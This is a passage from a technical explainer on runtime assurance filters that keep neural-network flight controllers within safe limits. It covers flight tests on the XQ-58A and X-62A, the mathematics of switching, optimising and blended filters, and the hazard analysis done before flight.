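# Runtime assurance filters for learned flight controllers: how they work and what flight tests show

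## What runtime assurance is and why learned flight controllers need it

Runtime assurance is a way of keeping a machine safe by monitoring it while it operates and intervening when it nears a limit, instead of proving in advance that its controller will never err. Engineers have applied it to cars, spacecraft, walking robots and aircraft. In aviation, it is a leading way to make neural network controllers safe. These controllers are hard to assure in advance because their behaviour comes from a large set of numbers (weights) set by training rather than by an engineer.

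In July 2023 the US Air Force flew the XQ-58A, a large jet-powered drone, under the command of neural networks that had learned to fly in simulation by trial, error and reward. Bowers and Thomas (2024) describe the protections around these networks in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*. Separate software on the drone compares altitude and airspeed with fixed bounds. If the drone crosses one, for example because a network commands too deep a dive, the software disables the network, brings roll and pitch to zero, holds the current speed and gives control to a pilot on the ground. Bowers and Thomas report no dive that triggered this response in flight, and the team could have rehearsed it only by flying the drone into the real limits.

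### The parts, and the path of one command

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) divides the control of such an aircraft among four parts. The primary controller flies the mission; it may be a human pilot, a neural network or any other software too complex to verify fully. The monitor tracks the aircraft's state and, in many designs, the primary controller's latest command. The backup controller computes a command that would take the aircraft to safety, such as rolling the wings level and pulling up. The decision logic chooses which command reaches the aircraft. The monitor, backup controller and decision logic together make up the safety filter. Some filters adjust or blend commands instead of switching between them, but they also sit between the primary controller and the aircraft.

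Learned controllers often leave the control surfaces to other software. The XQ-58A's networks output a load factor, a roll rate and a throttle setting. Load factor is lift divided by weight, which a crew feels as g. Roll rate is the speed at which the aircraft turns about its nose-to-tail axis, and bank is the angle to which that turning has tilted the wings. A simplified flight model in Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, ties these together:

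$$\dot{\theta} = \frac{g}{V}\left(N_z\cos\phi - \cos\theta\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle of the nose above the horizon, $\dot{\theta}$ its rate of change, $V$ the airspeed, $N_z$ the load factor, $\phi$ the bank angle and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. In level flight with the wings level, a load factor of 1 keeps the nose where it is. At 200 metres per second, a load factor of 0.5 lowers the nose by about 1.4 degrees per second, and a load factor of 1.5 raises it at the same rate. At 60 degrees of bank, $\cos\phi$ is 0.5, so only half the lift acts vertically and the aircraft needs a load factor of 2 to stay level. A recovery from a banked dive therefore rolls the wings level before pulling the nose up.

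A network might output a command of 0.5 g just above an altitude floor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) traces the path of such a command in a hypothetical flight test. The command goes first to the filter, which passes it on unchanged if it is safe and otherwise substitutes another, such as 1.5 g. A control selector then passes on either the filter's output or the commands of a human pilot on board. One of the two candidate aircraft for the test was the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 on which the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies experimental controllers. In Singletary and colleagues' own X-62A flights with a human pilot, one module converted the load factor into a pitch rate, and lower layers of the flight control system worked out how far to deflect the elevator, ailerons and rudder.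 Sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats.

Runtime assurance filters depend on fly-by-wire control, in which the stick sends electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces. A filter on such an aircraft only has to change the value of a command before it reaches the surfaces.

### Why ordinary verification fails for a neural network

Under DO-178C, the standard for software on civil aircraft, developers must show that their code does what its requirements state and nothing else. To show that it does nothing else, they trace each piece of code back to a requirement and check that tests based on the requirements exercise the code's whole structure, because a line that no test reaches may contain a function that no requirement calls for.

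Cofer (2020) argues in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that neither tracing code to design intent nor measuring test coverage works for a learned component. Tracing fails because a rule such as "stay above 10,000 feet" can't be located in the network's code or weights. Coverage fails because the code of a typical network is a few loops of multiplication and addition, and a single input runs nearly all of it. A tester can get close to full coverage with one test and still not know how the network will respond to the next input.

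Neural network controllers are also "difficult or impossible to certify" under the US military's airworthiness criteria, according to Hobbs (2023), because they are complex and some may keep learning in service. Mathematical proof is an alternative, and researchers have built networks with provable safety properties, but the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues finds that these systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. Regulators are writing new rules for the learned component itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidelines for machine learning list numerous assurance objectives, as He and Schumann note in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*.

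The remaining option is to fly the controller until its record shows it can be trusted. In their hazard analysis, Hobbs and colleagues write that an autonomous controller may need hundreds of billions of hours of testing. That figure is somewhat doubtful because they cite Kalra and Paddock's 2016 study *Driving to Safety* for it. The study is about how many miles a self-driving car would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability, not how many hours an aircraft would have to fly.

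The reasoning carries over all the same, and it is easy to redo for aircraft. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at a probability of $10^{-9}$, or about one in a billion flight hours. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of flying $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate lies below $10^{-9}$ must fly, without a single failure, for

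$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \times 10^{9} \text{ hours.}$$

A simple pass-or-fail demonstration would take a thousand aircraft, flying day and night, about 340 years, or roughly three billion flight hours. The published figure of hundreds of billions of hours is about a hundred times too high for that purpose. It fits the harder task of measuring a failure rate near one in a billion per hour to within ten per cent. At the same confidence, that would take nearly four hundred failures, and so nearly four hundred billion flight hours. Flight testing alone is impractical in either case, and it would have to start again from zero each time the network was retrained.

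### Envelope protection, warnings and safety pilots

An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, load factors and attitudes within which it can fly safely. Many fly-by-wire aircraft already have envelope protection, which limits quantities such as load factor, bank and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). This overlaps with runtime assurance, and Hobbs and colleagues count it as one application of runtime assurance in their tutorial. In practice, the two differ in what the software checks. Envelope protection mostly keeps individual quantities within limits, but an aircraft can stay within those limits and still fly into a hillside.

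The XQ-58A had such caps, limiters that clipped each of the network's commands to a minimum and a maximum. Bowers and Thomas found that the limiters did not prevent unsafe combinations of individually acceptable commands. The limiters also kept no history, so a growing oscillation could pass through them as long as each command stayed within its limits. A filter guarding an altitude floor has to determine whether the aircraft could still recover above the floor after a command goes through. The crudest filters use a fixed bound set far enough above the floor to leave room to recover, while others repeatedly predict the recovery during flight.

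A warning system relies on the pilot or controller to recover the aircraft. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" and later "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another jet, radioed three times to order a recovery, but the unconscious student could not respond. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the automatic ground collision avoidance system saved the student by rolling the wings level and pulling up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A neural network also cannot act on a spoken warning unless someone has trained it to.

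A safety pilot can intervene for reasons that no software monitors. In a hypothetical test analysed by Hobbs and colleagues, a network flies a wingman aircraft into formation behind a piloted leader. The filter prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside a geofence, while a separate envelope monitor checks variables such as angle of attack, sideslip and speed. The safety pilot backs up the filter and also watches for less clear-cut dangers, such as losing sight of the leader or lingering in its jet wash. Hobbs and colleagues count the pilot as a third runtime assurance system, a nondeterministic one. That is a fair description of the control loop, but a pilot's timely takeover is evidence about the pilot, and it would be misleading to count it in the filter's favour.

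The envelope monitor on the X-62A uses a deliberately reduced envelope so that the safety pilot has room to recover when it disengages the experimental controller. Kerianne Hobbs calls this "the sandbox you're allowed to fly in" in an interview with Castrejon (2023), *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (AFRL is the Air Force Research Laboratory). Test teams may also set a minimum altitude. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* lists one of 10,000 feet among the "knock-it-off" criteria, the conditions for breaking off, in dogfights that AI agents flew on the X-62A. The U.S. Air Force (2026) reports a test mission on 29 April 2026 in a programme that tried out enhanced rules on the X-62A for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits that users set.

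### Latched and unlatched intervention

Filters differ in when they return control to the primary controller after taking over. An unlatched filter returns control as soon as the condition that triggered it clears. A latched filter keeps control until a separate release condition is met, such as a set time on the recovery path, a particular attitude or a human decision.

Whether the filter latches matters most when the primary controller keeps making the same mistake. If a network steadily steers the aircraft towards the floor, an unlatched switching filter pulls up, returns control once the danger clears, and has to pull up again when the network descends. This alternation, called chatter, wears out actuators and interrupts equipment on board. A common remedy is hysteresis, which means setting the release point some distance inside the intervention point. Latching avoids the quick alternation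 altogether but interrupts the mission for longer.

The XQ-58A's trip was latched in the strictest sense, since it ended with a remote pilot in control. Automatic ground collision avoidance latches only briefly, until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. In a flight test, a full disengagement also stops data collection, so Hobbs and colleagues wanted to know how much buffer their filter would need to keep the envelope monitor from ending tests too often.

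### What the filter takes on

Runtime assurance lets engineers base the safety argument on a small component they can verify instead of a large one they cannot. According to the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, verifying the filter gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. This already saves time on the X-62A, where, according to an official whom AFRL quotes, safety trips let a team fly its AI agents, update them with flight data and fly them again within hours. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, a 2023 paper, calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, and a standard for unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269, already describes the architecture.

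Runtime assurance works only if the filter itself can be verified, which is a reason not to build it from another neural network. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone controller that first used a learned safety layer, but the developers found its limits in their own evaluation. Their second version puts a deterministic shield with no learned parameters between the learned policy and the flight controller. The shield runs 100 times a second and enforces rules such as a minimum altitude.

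In principle, the filter works the same way whether commands come from a pilot or a network, and a proof that covers every possible command covers both. A flight test, however, samples only the commands issued during that test, and a network may issue sequences that no pilot would think of. Success with a human pilot therefore supports the proof's assumptions about the aircraft but doesn't show how well the filter works with a learned controller.

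Those assumptions begin with the filter's model of the aircraft. Singletary and colleagues modelled an F-16 as a point mass in still air, and they state that the safety guarantees depend on the choice of model. Intervention also changes how the aircraft responds. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) examines a filter that kept pitch rate within bounds but, while active, changed the behaviour of the whole control loop, so the original controller's robustness margins (its allowance for error) were no longer guaranteed.

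Runtime assurance also depends on reliable sensor data. If the inertial navigation system fails, a ground-avoidance system could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so designers add checks that block a recovery based on bad data. Designing a filter to allow for bad data may not be enough to make it effective. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two ways of protecting a learned policy that keeps small drones apart when satellite navigation degrades. Filtering the policy's actions brought no measurable gain in safety. The filter looked only one step ahead and discarded the longer avoidance manoeuvres that the policy had learned. Correcting the observations fed to the policy, using the same worst-case estimate, cut near mid-air collisions by 90%. That result is hard to reconcile with the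 idea that the primary controller can be arbitrarily poor, and the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues warns that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in that controller.

Someone must also choose the limits, and a limit is useful only if a simple monitor can check it and a simple backup can respect it. Cofer questions whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For an altitude floor this seems possible, since the monitor needs little more than height, motion and one recovery manoeuvre. It was harder in Cofer's demonstration, where a network steered a taxiing aircraft along a centreline from camera images. That system needed separate monitors based on satellite navigation, inertial sensors and conventional image processing, plus software to choose among them. The taxiing aircraft could at least stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft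 in flight cannot, so its backup has to end in a manoeuvre it can safely sustain, such as flying a circle.

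## How a filter decides when and how to override

An altitude floor, a geofence or a g limit divides the states of an aircraft into permitted and forbidden ones. The state, written $x$, is the list of numbers needed to predict the motion, such as position, speed, pitch, bank and load factor. Engineers express each limit as a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive while the aircraft respects the limit. For a floor at altitude $H_{\min}$ the function is $h(x) = H - H_{\min}$, and for several limits at once it is the smallest of the separate functions. The states that respect every limit form the constraint set:

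$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$$

A filter that only checked whether the aircraft was in this set would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't brake in time.

### Invariant sets and states that are already lost

Consider a jet flying at 200 metres per second in a 5-degree dive towards an altitude floor, with its wings level. After a command to pull up, one second passes before the load factor builds, and the jet then pulls 3 g. During the delay it sinks at $200 \sin 5^\circ \approx 17.4$ metres per second, so it loses about 17 metres. In the pull-up its path follows an arc of radius

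$$r = \frac{V^2}{g(N_z - 1)} = \frac{200^2}{9.81 \times 2} \approx 2040 \text{ metres,}$$

and levelling off from 5 degrees costs $r(1 - \cos 5^\circ)$, or about 8 metres. The whole recovery uses about 25 metres of height.

At 15 metres above the floor, the jet is within its limit, but no command can keep it there, because it will lose 17 metres during the delay alone. At 21 metres, a 3 g pull-up would take the jet through the floor, while a 6 g pull-up would lose about 20.5 metres and just clear it.

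Control theorists describe the difference with invariant sets. A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if an aircraft that starts inside it never leaves. It is control invariant if at least one controller can keep the aircraft inside with commands the aircraft can carry out. The viability kernel is the largest control invariant part of the constraint set, and outside it no controller can prevent a violation. The state at 21 metres lies inside the kernel of a jet that can pull 6 g, but outside the set that a 3 g recovery keeps safe. Forward invariance depends on the controller as well as the aircraft, so a filter with a weak backup manoeuvre has to intervene earlier than one with a strong manoeuvre on the same aircraft.

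Nagumo's theorem gives a way to check whether a set is forward invariant. It uses a smooth function that is positive inside the set and zero on its edge. Under mild conditions, the set is forward invariant exactly when that function never decreases over time at the edge. Engineers need to check only the edge, because the aircraft's state changes continuously and can't leave the set without crossing the edge.

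### Explicit and implicit monitors

An explicit monitor compares the current state with a safe set that engineers worked out before the flight. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, start from the requirement that two spacecraft must not touch and turn it into a braking rule:

$$\sqrt{2a_{\max}(d - d_{\min})} + \dot{d} \ge 0$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the craft, $d_{\min}$ is the sum of their radii, $\dot{d}$ is the rate of change of that distance (negative when the craft are getting closer), and $a_{\max}$ is the braking acceleration. Dunlap and colleagues calculate $a_{\max}$ by taking the acceleration the thrusters can produce and subtracting the largest opposing acceleration that orbital motion could cause.

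The diving jet has a similar rule. Its height above the floor must be at least the height it would lose while recovering, which is 25 metres in a 5-degree dive, 66 metres at 10 degrees and about 190 metres at 20 degrees. A computer can evaluate such a rule almost instantly, but this one covers only wings-level flight at one speed. A simple formula rarely exists when the rule must also account for bank, roll rate and a geofence.

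Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general method that computes the viability kernel by solving a partial differential equation, usually over a grid of states. A grid with 50 points for each of eight state variables would have about 39 trillion points. Sum-of-squares optimisation, which searches for a polynomial that marks out a safe region, avoids the grid but still takes a lot of computation. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the explicit safe sets engineers can find for complex systems may be much smaller than the largest one possible.

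An implicit monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state many times a second, so it needs no precomputed map of the safe region. It checks that the simulated path respects every limit and ends in a backup set, a small region where the backup controller can keep the aircraft indefinitely. The backup set may be a hover for a drone, and it is level flight at or above the floor for the diving jet.

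Singletary and colleagues combine the two checks in one number, the implicit safety function:

$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{ h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{0 \le t \le T} h\big(\varphi_b(t,x)\big) \right\}$$

In this formula, $\varphi_b(t,x)$ is the state the aircraft would reach after $t$ seconds under the backup controller, $T$ is the length of the prediction, and $h_b$ is a function that is zero or positive inside the backup set. If the prediction ends well inside the backup set, $h_I$ for an altitude floor is the clearance at the lowest point of the predicted recovery. A jet 125 metres above the floor in the 5-degree dive has an $h_I$ of 100 metres, because the recovery would take 25 metres of altitude. At 25 metres above the floor, $h_I$ is zero.

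By the backup-set theorem, the states with $h_I \ge 0$ form a forward invariant set under the backup controller, meaning that an aircraft that starts in this backup set stays in it. Suppose a ten-second prediction respects every limit and ends in the backup set, and the aircraft then flies the backup manoeuvre for one second. The new prediction consists of the remaining nine seconds of the old one, which have already passed the check, and one more second that starts in the backup set. The aircraft stays in the set during that second, so that second is safe too and the check passes again. The same reasoning applies after each further second, so a finite prediction guarantees safety for as long as the backup controller flies.

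With a prediction of zero length, the safe set is no larger than the backup set. A longer prediction enlarges the safe set but is more sensitive to noise and modelling errors, so engineers may prefer to start from a larger backup set. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) presents a method that computes a larger backup set before the flight and extends the backup controller to match.

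The choice of manoeuvre also matters. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues found in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) that, for many practical problems, a good backup policy gives a safe set close to the largest possible. A filter can also simulate several manoeuvres and wait to override until the last workable one is about to stop working. Hobbs and colleagues describe this approach as popular.

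Implicit monitors adapt easily to changes such as a moved geofence or a lighter aircraft, because the software only has to update the simulation. An explicit set may need to be recomputed. A gap remains between the theorem and the software because the computer checks the predicted path only at separate moments. At ten checks per simulated second, the jet travels 20 metres between checks. Hobbs and colleagues consider this good enough for most practical purposes but not strictly a proof. Shorter time steps or slightly tighter limits can close the gap.

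### Switching filters

A switching filter with an implicit monitor repeats four steps in every control period:

1. It predicts the state one period ahead if the aircraft carries out the requested command.
2. From that predicted state, it simulates the backup manoeuvre.
3. If the simulated path respects every limit and ends in the backup set, it passes the request on unchanged.
4. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's command.

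The filter accepts a request only if the aircraft will still be able to recover one period later, so the backup manoeuvre will work if the next request fails the check. An explicit switching filter uses a lookup in the precomputed safe set instead of the simulation in step 2.

In the worked example, the filter must act about 25 metres above the floor. If the pilot or network commands 0.5 g, which steepens the dive, the filter passes the command on until the jet reaches that height, then commands 3 g. Because the filter looks one period ahead, it acts higher than calculated, by at most about 0.9 metres in this dive at 20 decisions a second.

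*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews this design under the name model predictive shielding and identifies one reason it may override the primary controller unnecessarily. The filter checks whether the backup manoeuvre would work, even if the primary controller was about to level off by itself. An alternative design, gatekeeper, simulates the primary controller for some time before the simulated switch to the backup, and looks for the latest safe switching time. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the primary controller in command wherever model predictive shielding does, and it may do so in other states too.

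That extra freedom depends on predicting what the primary controller will do. Software can predict a neural network by running a copy of it on simulated states, but it can't do the same for a human pilot. In any state that gatekeeper accepts and model predictive shielding rejects, the backup manoeuvre would no longer work one period later, so safety depends for a while on the network flying as predicted. Runtime assurance is supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

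### Optimising filters

An optimising filter limits how quickly the aircraft may approach the edge of the safe set. It uses a control barrier function, a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and for which some command always satisfies the barrier condition:

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

Here $u$ is the command, $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (The general theory allows an increasing function of $h$ in place of the constant.) Far from the edge, the condition permits a fast approach. At the edge, where $h = 0$, it permits no further approach and becomes Nagumo's condition. Even if the aircraft always approaches as fast as the condition permits, $h(t) = h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which gets closer to zero without reaching it.

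In every control period, the filter looks for the command closest to the request that satisfies the condition:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{desired}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

In the usual aircraft models $\dot{h}$ depends linearly on the command, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem with fast standard solvers. With a single constraint and no limits on the command, no solver is necessary. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, use a closed-form solution, which in its simplest version is

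$$u^* = u_{\text{desired}} + \max\left(0, -\frac{a}{\|b\|^2}\right) b^{\top}, \qquad a = \dot{h}(x, u_{\text{desired}}) + \alpha h(x),$$

where $b$ measures how strongly each part of the command affects $\dot{h}$. If $a$ is zero or positive, the request already satisfies the condition and passes unchanged. If $a$ is negative, the filter shifts the command by the smallest amount that satisfies it.

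Finding a valid function $h$ is the hard part. The plain height above the floor doesn't work for the jet, because its rate of change is $V \sin\theta$, which contains no load factor. A pull on the stick changes the pitch first and the sink rate only as a result. The predicted clearance after a 3 g pull-up is a better choice. If the load factor responds at once, without the one-second delay, this clearance changes in a shallow dive of angle $\gamma$ at the rate

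$$\dot{h} \approx -V \sin\gamma \,\frac{3 - N_z}{2}.$$

When the jet pulls 3 g, it is flying the predicted recovery, so the clearance stays constant. With $\alpha = 0.2$ per second and a 5-degree dive, the barrier condition requires a load factor of at least $3 - 0.2h/8.7$, where $h$ is the clearance in metres. A request for 0.5 g passes unchanged if the clearance is above about 109 metres. The filter raises it to 0.7 g at 100 metres and 2.4 g at 25 metres.

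A badly chosen barrier function can make the filter useless. For a geofence, Molnar and colleagues first tried a function that combined distance with closing speed. The function did not include bank, so the filter could not make the aircraft turn, and in simulation it commanded the aircraft to slow down and stop in front of the fence. They then enabled the filter to bank the aircraft by using backstepping, which calculates the turn rate needed for safety and adds a penalty to the barrier function when the actual turn rate differs from the needed one.

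Limits on the command can also leave the quadratic program without a solution. In a simple example in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), one safety condition requires a command of at least 2.6, but the actuator can deliver only 2. Clipping the command or relaxing the safety condition produces a command the aircraft can execute, but Molnar and colleagues note that either step loses the formal guarantee. Mousavi and colleagues instead retune the filter so that the system approaches its limits more slowly. This shrinks the set of permitted starting states, but a valid command exists in all of them.

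Another approach is to build the barrier conditions from $h_I$. The backup controller's command then satisfies them, so the program always has a solution within the actuator limits. The backup manoeuvre only defines the conditions, and the aircraft need not fly it. This approach takes a lot of computation because the filter has to calculate how a small change in the current state would shift each point of the predicted path. For a model with eight state variables, that adds 64 equations to the eight that describe the motion, and each checked point on the path adds a constraint. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) gives a closed-form solution for this kind of filter, so it no longer needs a solver, though it still has to predict the path.

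### Blended filters

A blended filter uses $h_I$ directly and does not need to know how it varies with the state. It mixes the requested command with the backup command:

$$u = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{\text{desired}} + \lambda\, u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\, h_I)}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is close to 0 far from the limits, where the primary controller has almost full control, and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set. The constant $\beta$ sets how close to the edge the transfer takes place. Singletary, Swann and colleagues flew an early version on a small drone (*Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, 2022). A later version flew on the X-62A with a human pilot.

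Suppose $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, the pilot requests 0.5 g and the backup command is 3 g. At $h_I = 100$ metres, $\lambda$ is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, and the filter commands $0.865 \times 0.5 + 0.135 \times 3 \approx 0.84$ g. The dive still steepens, but more slowly than the pilot asked. At $h_I = 25$ metres, $\lambda$ is about 0.61 and the filter commands 2.0 g, which pulls the nose up firmly.

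Between those points, the blend passes through 1 g, the load factor for level flight, at $\lambda = 0.2$, where $h_I$ is about 80 metres. A pilot or network that continually commands 0.5 g will therefore fly roughly level about 80 metres above the floor, perhaps oscillating around that height. Raising $\beta$ to 0.1 per metre would lower the height to 16 metres, but the filter would then take over much more abruptly.

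To leave the safe set, an aircraft with a blended filter would have to pass through a state where $h_I = 0$. There $\lambda$ is 1, so the aircraft receives exactly the backup command. Because the set is forward invariant under the backup controller, the aircraft can't be moving outwards at that point, and by Nagumo's theorem it stays inside. This proof holds whatever the primary controller requests.

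The theorem requires that a small change in state cause only a proportionately small change in the blended command. The request may still jump from one moment to the next, so the theorem allows for sudden stick movements and for a network that updates its output at intervals. Load factor limits are easy to respect because a weighted average of two permitted load factors is also permitted.

Averaging the two commands can still produce a poor manoeuvre. If a network turns right to avoid a geofence and the backup controller turns left, the blend may fly straight ahead. The aircraft then loses margin until $\lambda$ is large enough for the blend to turn left. A drone can also get stuck at the boundary, where the operator has no authority left. In the racing-drone paper, Singletary and colleagues therefore recommend a backup controller that moves the drone away from the boundary rather than just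 stopping it there.

### The three designs compared

The table shows the load factor each design commands in the 5-degree dive when the primary controller commands 0.5 g. The optimising filter uses $\alpha = 0.2$ per second and assumes an immediate response, and the blended filter uses $\beta = 0.02$ per metre.

| Predicted clearance after recovery | Switching | Optimising | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
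| 150 m | 0.5 g | 0.5 g | 0.6 g |
| 100 m | 0.5 g | 0.7 g | 0.8 g |
| 25 m | 0.5 g | 2.4 g | 2.0 g |
| 0 m | 3 g | 3 g | 3 g |

The switching filter is the least conservative in that it leaves the request unchanged for longest. The optimising filter intervenes earlier but still lets the jet use all the airspace down to the floor, because the barrier condition slows the jet's approach to the floor without stopping it at a particular height. With these settings, the clearance can shrink by a factor of about 2.7 every five seconds. The blended filter is the most conservative here, since a jet under a steady 0.5 g request never settles much below 80 metres.

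Optimising filters can lose some of this advantage when several limits apply. They need a smooth function, so Molnar and colleagues replace the minimum of the separate functions with a smooth approximation. With their settings and three limits, the approximation can be up to 157 metres smaller than the true margin. A blended filter can use the minimum itself.

Switching and blending require less computation than an optimising filter based on the same backup simulation. All three simulate the backup manoeuvre once in each period, but the optimising filter also needs the sensitivity equations and usually a solver. Singletary and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such an optimisation program typically required a desktop-class processor to run in real time, whereas their blended filter ran on a 10-gram microcontroller. An optimising filter with an explicit barrier function may require less computation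 than either switching or blending, because it simulates nothing in flight. It also needs no backup controller, at least while the optimisation program has a solution.

The last two rows of the table show the difference in smoothness. The switching filter jumps by 2.5 g, and an unlatched one may then chatter between the two commands. The other designs change the load factor gradually. An optimising filter's command still has a kink where the barrier condition starts to take effect, which Molnar and colleagues smooth out with a modified formula.

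Once a switching filter intervenes, the primary controller has no authority. A blended filter always leaves it some authority inside the safe set, but reduces the weight of every request, including helpful ones. At a clearance of 25 metres, a pilot who asks for 4 g to get away from the floor gets 3.4 g, and a harmless roll command also loses 61% of its weight. An optimising filter would pass both requests unchanged, because neither brings the jet closer to the floor too quickly. In the racing-drone paper, Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that an optimising filter allows fast motion along a boundary and theirs doesn't. They consider this unimportant for a geofence, but it would matter in a race with obstacles.

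Predictive-control filters search in each period for a sequence of commands that starts close to the request and ends in a backup set, rather than relying on a fixed backup manoeuvre. This can recover the aircraft from states where a standard pull-up or turn would fail, but the search is much larger and may not finish in time. If it doesn't, the aircraft can continue along the last safe trajectory the filter found. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the search needs no verification if a trusted monitor checks each trajectory before the aircraft relies on it, so even a neural network could propose the trajectories.

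### What the guarantees assume

The theorems apply to a mathematical model, and the worked example shows how quickly errors in that model use up the margin. The 25-metre figure assumes that the dive stays at 5 degrees during the one-second delay. If the jet is still flying the earlier 0.5 g command during that second, the dive steepens to 6.4 degrees and the recovery needs about 33 metres. A model that left out the current load factor would therefore make the filter act roughly 7 metres too low. A steady downdraught of 5 metres per second would add about 10 metres to the height lost. An altimeter that reads 10 metres too high would make the filter act 10 metres too low, because the filter treats the measured state as the true one.

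Engineers can add a fixed buffer, for example by making a switching filter act at $h_I = 20$ metres instead of zero. More formal methods build the uncertainty into the filter. Hobbs and colleagues describe a robust barrier condition that must hold for every disturbance within a stated range, and implicit monitors that predict a tube of possible paths instead of a single path. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) extends the backup method to disturbances, and *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds estimates of the uncertainty. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) addresses errors in the measured state. All these methods need a bound on the error, and a large bound makes the filter intervene earlier even on calm days.

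The aircraft must also be able to carry out the backup command. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of airspeed, so a jet can't pull 3 g below about 1.7 times its level-flight stalling speed. If a filter predicted a 3 g recovery at a lower speed, its guarantee would be invalid even with perfect sensors and still air.

The backup set has to be invariant. Level flight above a floor qualifies only if the engine can maintain speed and the backup controller stops pulling up once the jet is level. If the controller held 3 g, the jet would continue into a loop. A set that is safe for one limit may be unsafe for another. For example, straight and level flight stays above an altitude floor but eventually crosses a geofence. A level turn can stay within both limits, but it needs room. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, its radius is about 2.4 kilometres.

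The theorems cover only an aircraft that starts inside the safe set. If a gust pushes it outside, an optimising filter may find no valid command, and Hobbs and colleagues advise having a backup controller ready to bring the aircraft back in. The blended formula already does something similar. It keeps $\lambda$ at 1 whenever $h_I$ is negative, which leaves the backup controller in full control. Whether the aircraft gets back inside before it breaks a limit depends on the manoeuvre and on how far out the gust pushed it.

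## Hazard analysis and certification arguments made before flight

The proofs behind a filter assume that the estimate of the aircraft's state is correct and that the aircraft carries out the filter's command. They don't cover a position report that arrives late, a speed sent in feet per second but read as knots, or a pilot who switches the filter on after the aircraft has crossed the fence. Engineers look for such faults on paper before flight. Hobbs and colleagues did this for Have Leash, their hypothetical formation test, and describe their analysis as the first of its kind for a neural network bounded by runtime assurance.

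### How the analysis works

Older methods of hazard analysis focus mostly on parts that can break. Systems-theoretic process analysis also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly or a person misreads the situation. The analyst draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers and the things they control, with an arrow for each command and feedback signal. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller sends it in the wrong situation, fails to send it when needed, sends it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. The analyst records each case as an unsafe control action, writes scenarios that explain how it could happen, and sets a requirement for each scenario.

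The hazard analysis begins with a list of unacceptable losses. For Have Leash, these are death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, entry into prohibited airspace, and a failed mission. Six hazards could lead to these losses: the aircraft could come too close to another aircraft or the ground, lose control, leave its permitted airspace, manoeuvre hard enough to hurt the pilot or overstress the structure, fail to store its data, or not carry out the planned test.

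The list of hazards includes violent manoeuvres because of a "do no harm" rule written for automatic ground collision avoidance. The rule applies to the filter as much as to the network, since a recovery that avoids the lead aircraft but injures the safety pilot is still an accident. Lost data is also on the list because the crew would have to repeat the test and face its risks again.

### One unsafe command, from hazard to requirement

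In the Have Leash diagram, the filter sends commands to the control selector, a switch that determines which commands reach the aircraft. A filter command that brings the wingman too close to the leader is an unsafe control action, and the hazard is loss of separation. Hobbs and colleagues list nine scenarios that could produce such a command. In one, the leader's reported position is wrong, so the filter computes a path that avoids the reported position instead of the actual one.

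Under the matching requirement, the filter must compare every input with that input's recent history and with what the aircraft can physically do. If a value fails that test, the filter must alert the safety pilot that it is in a failed state.

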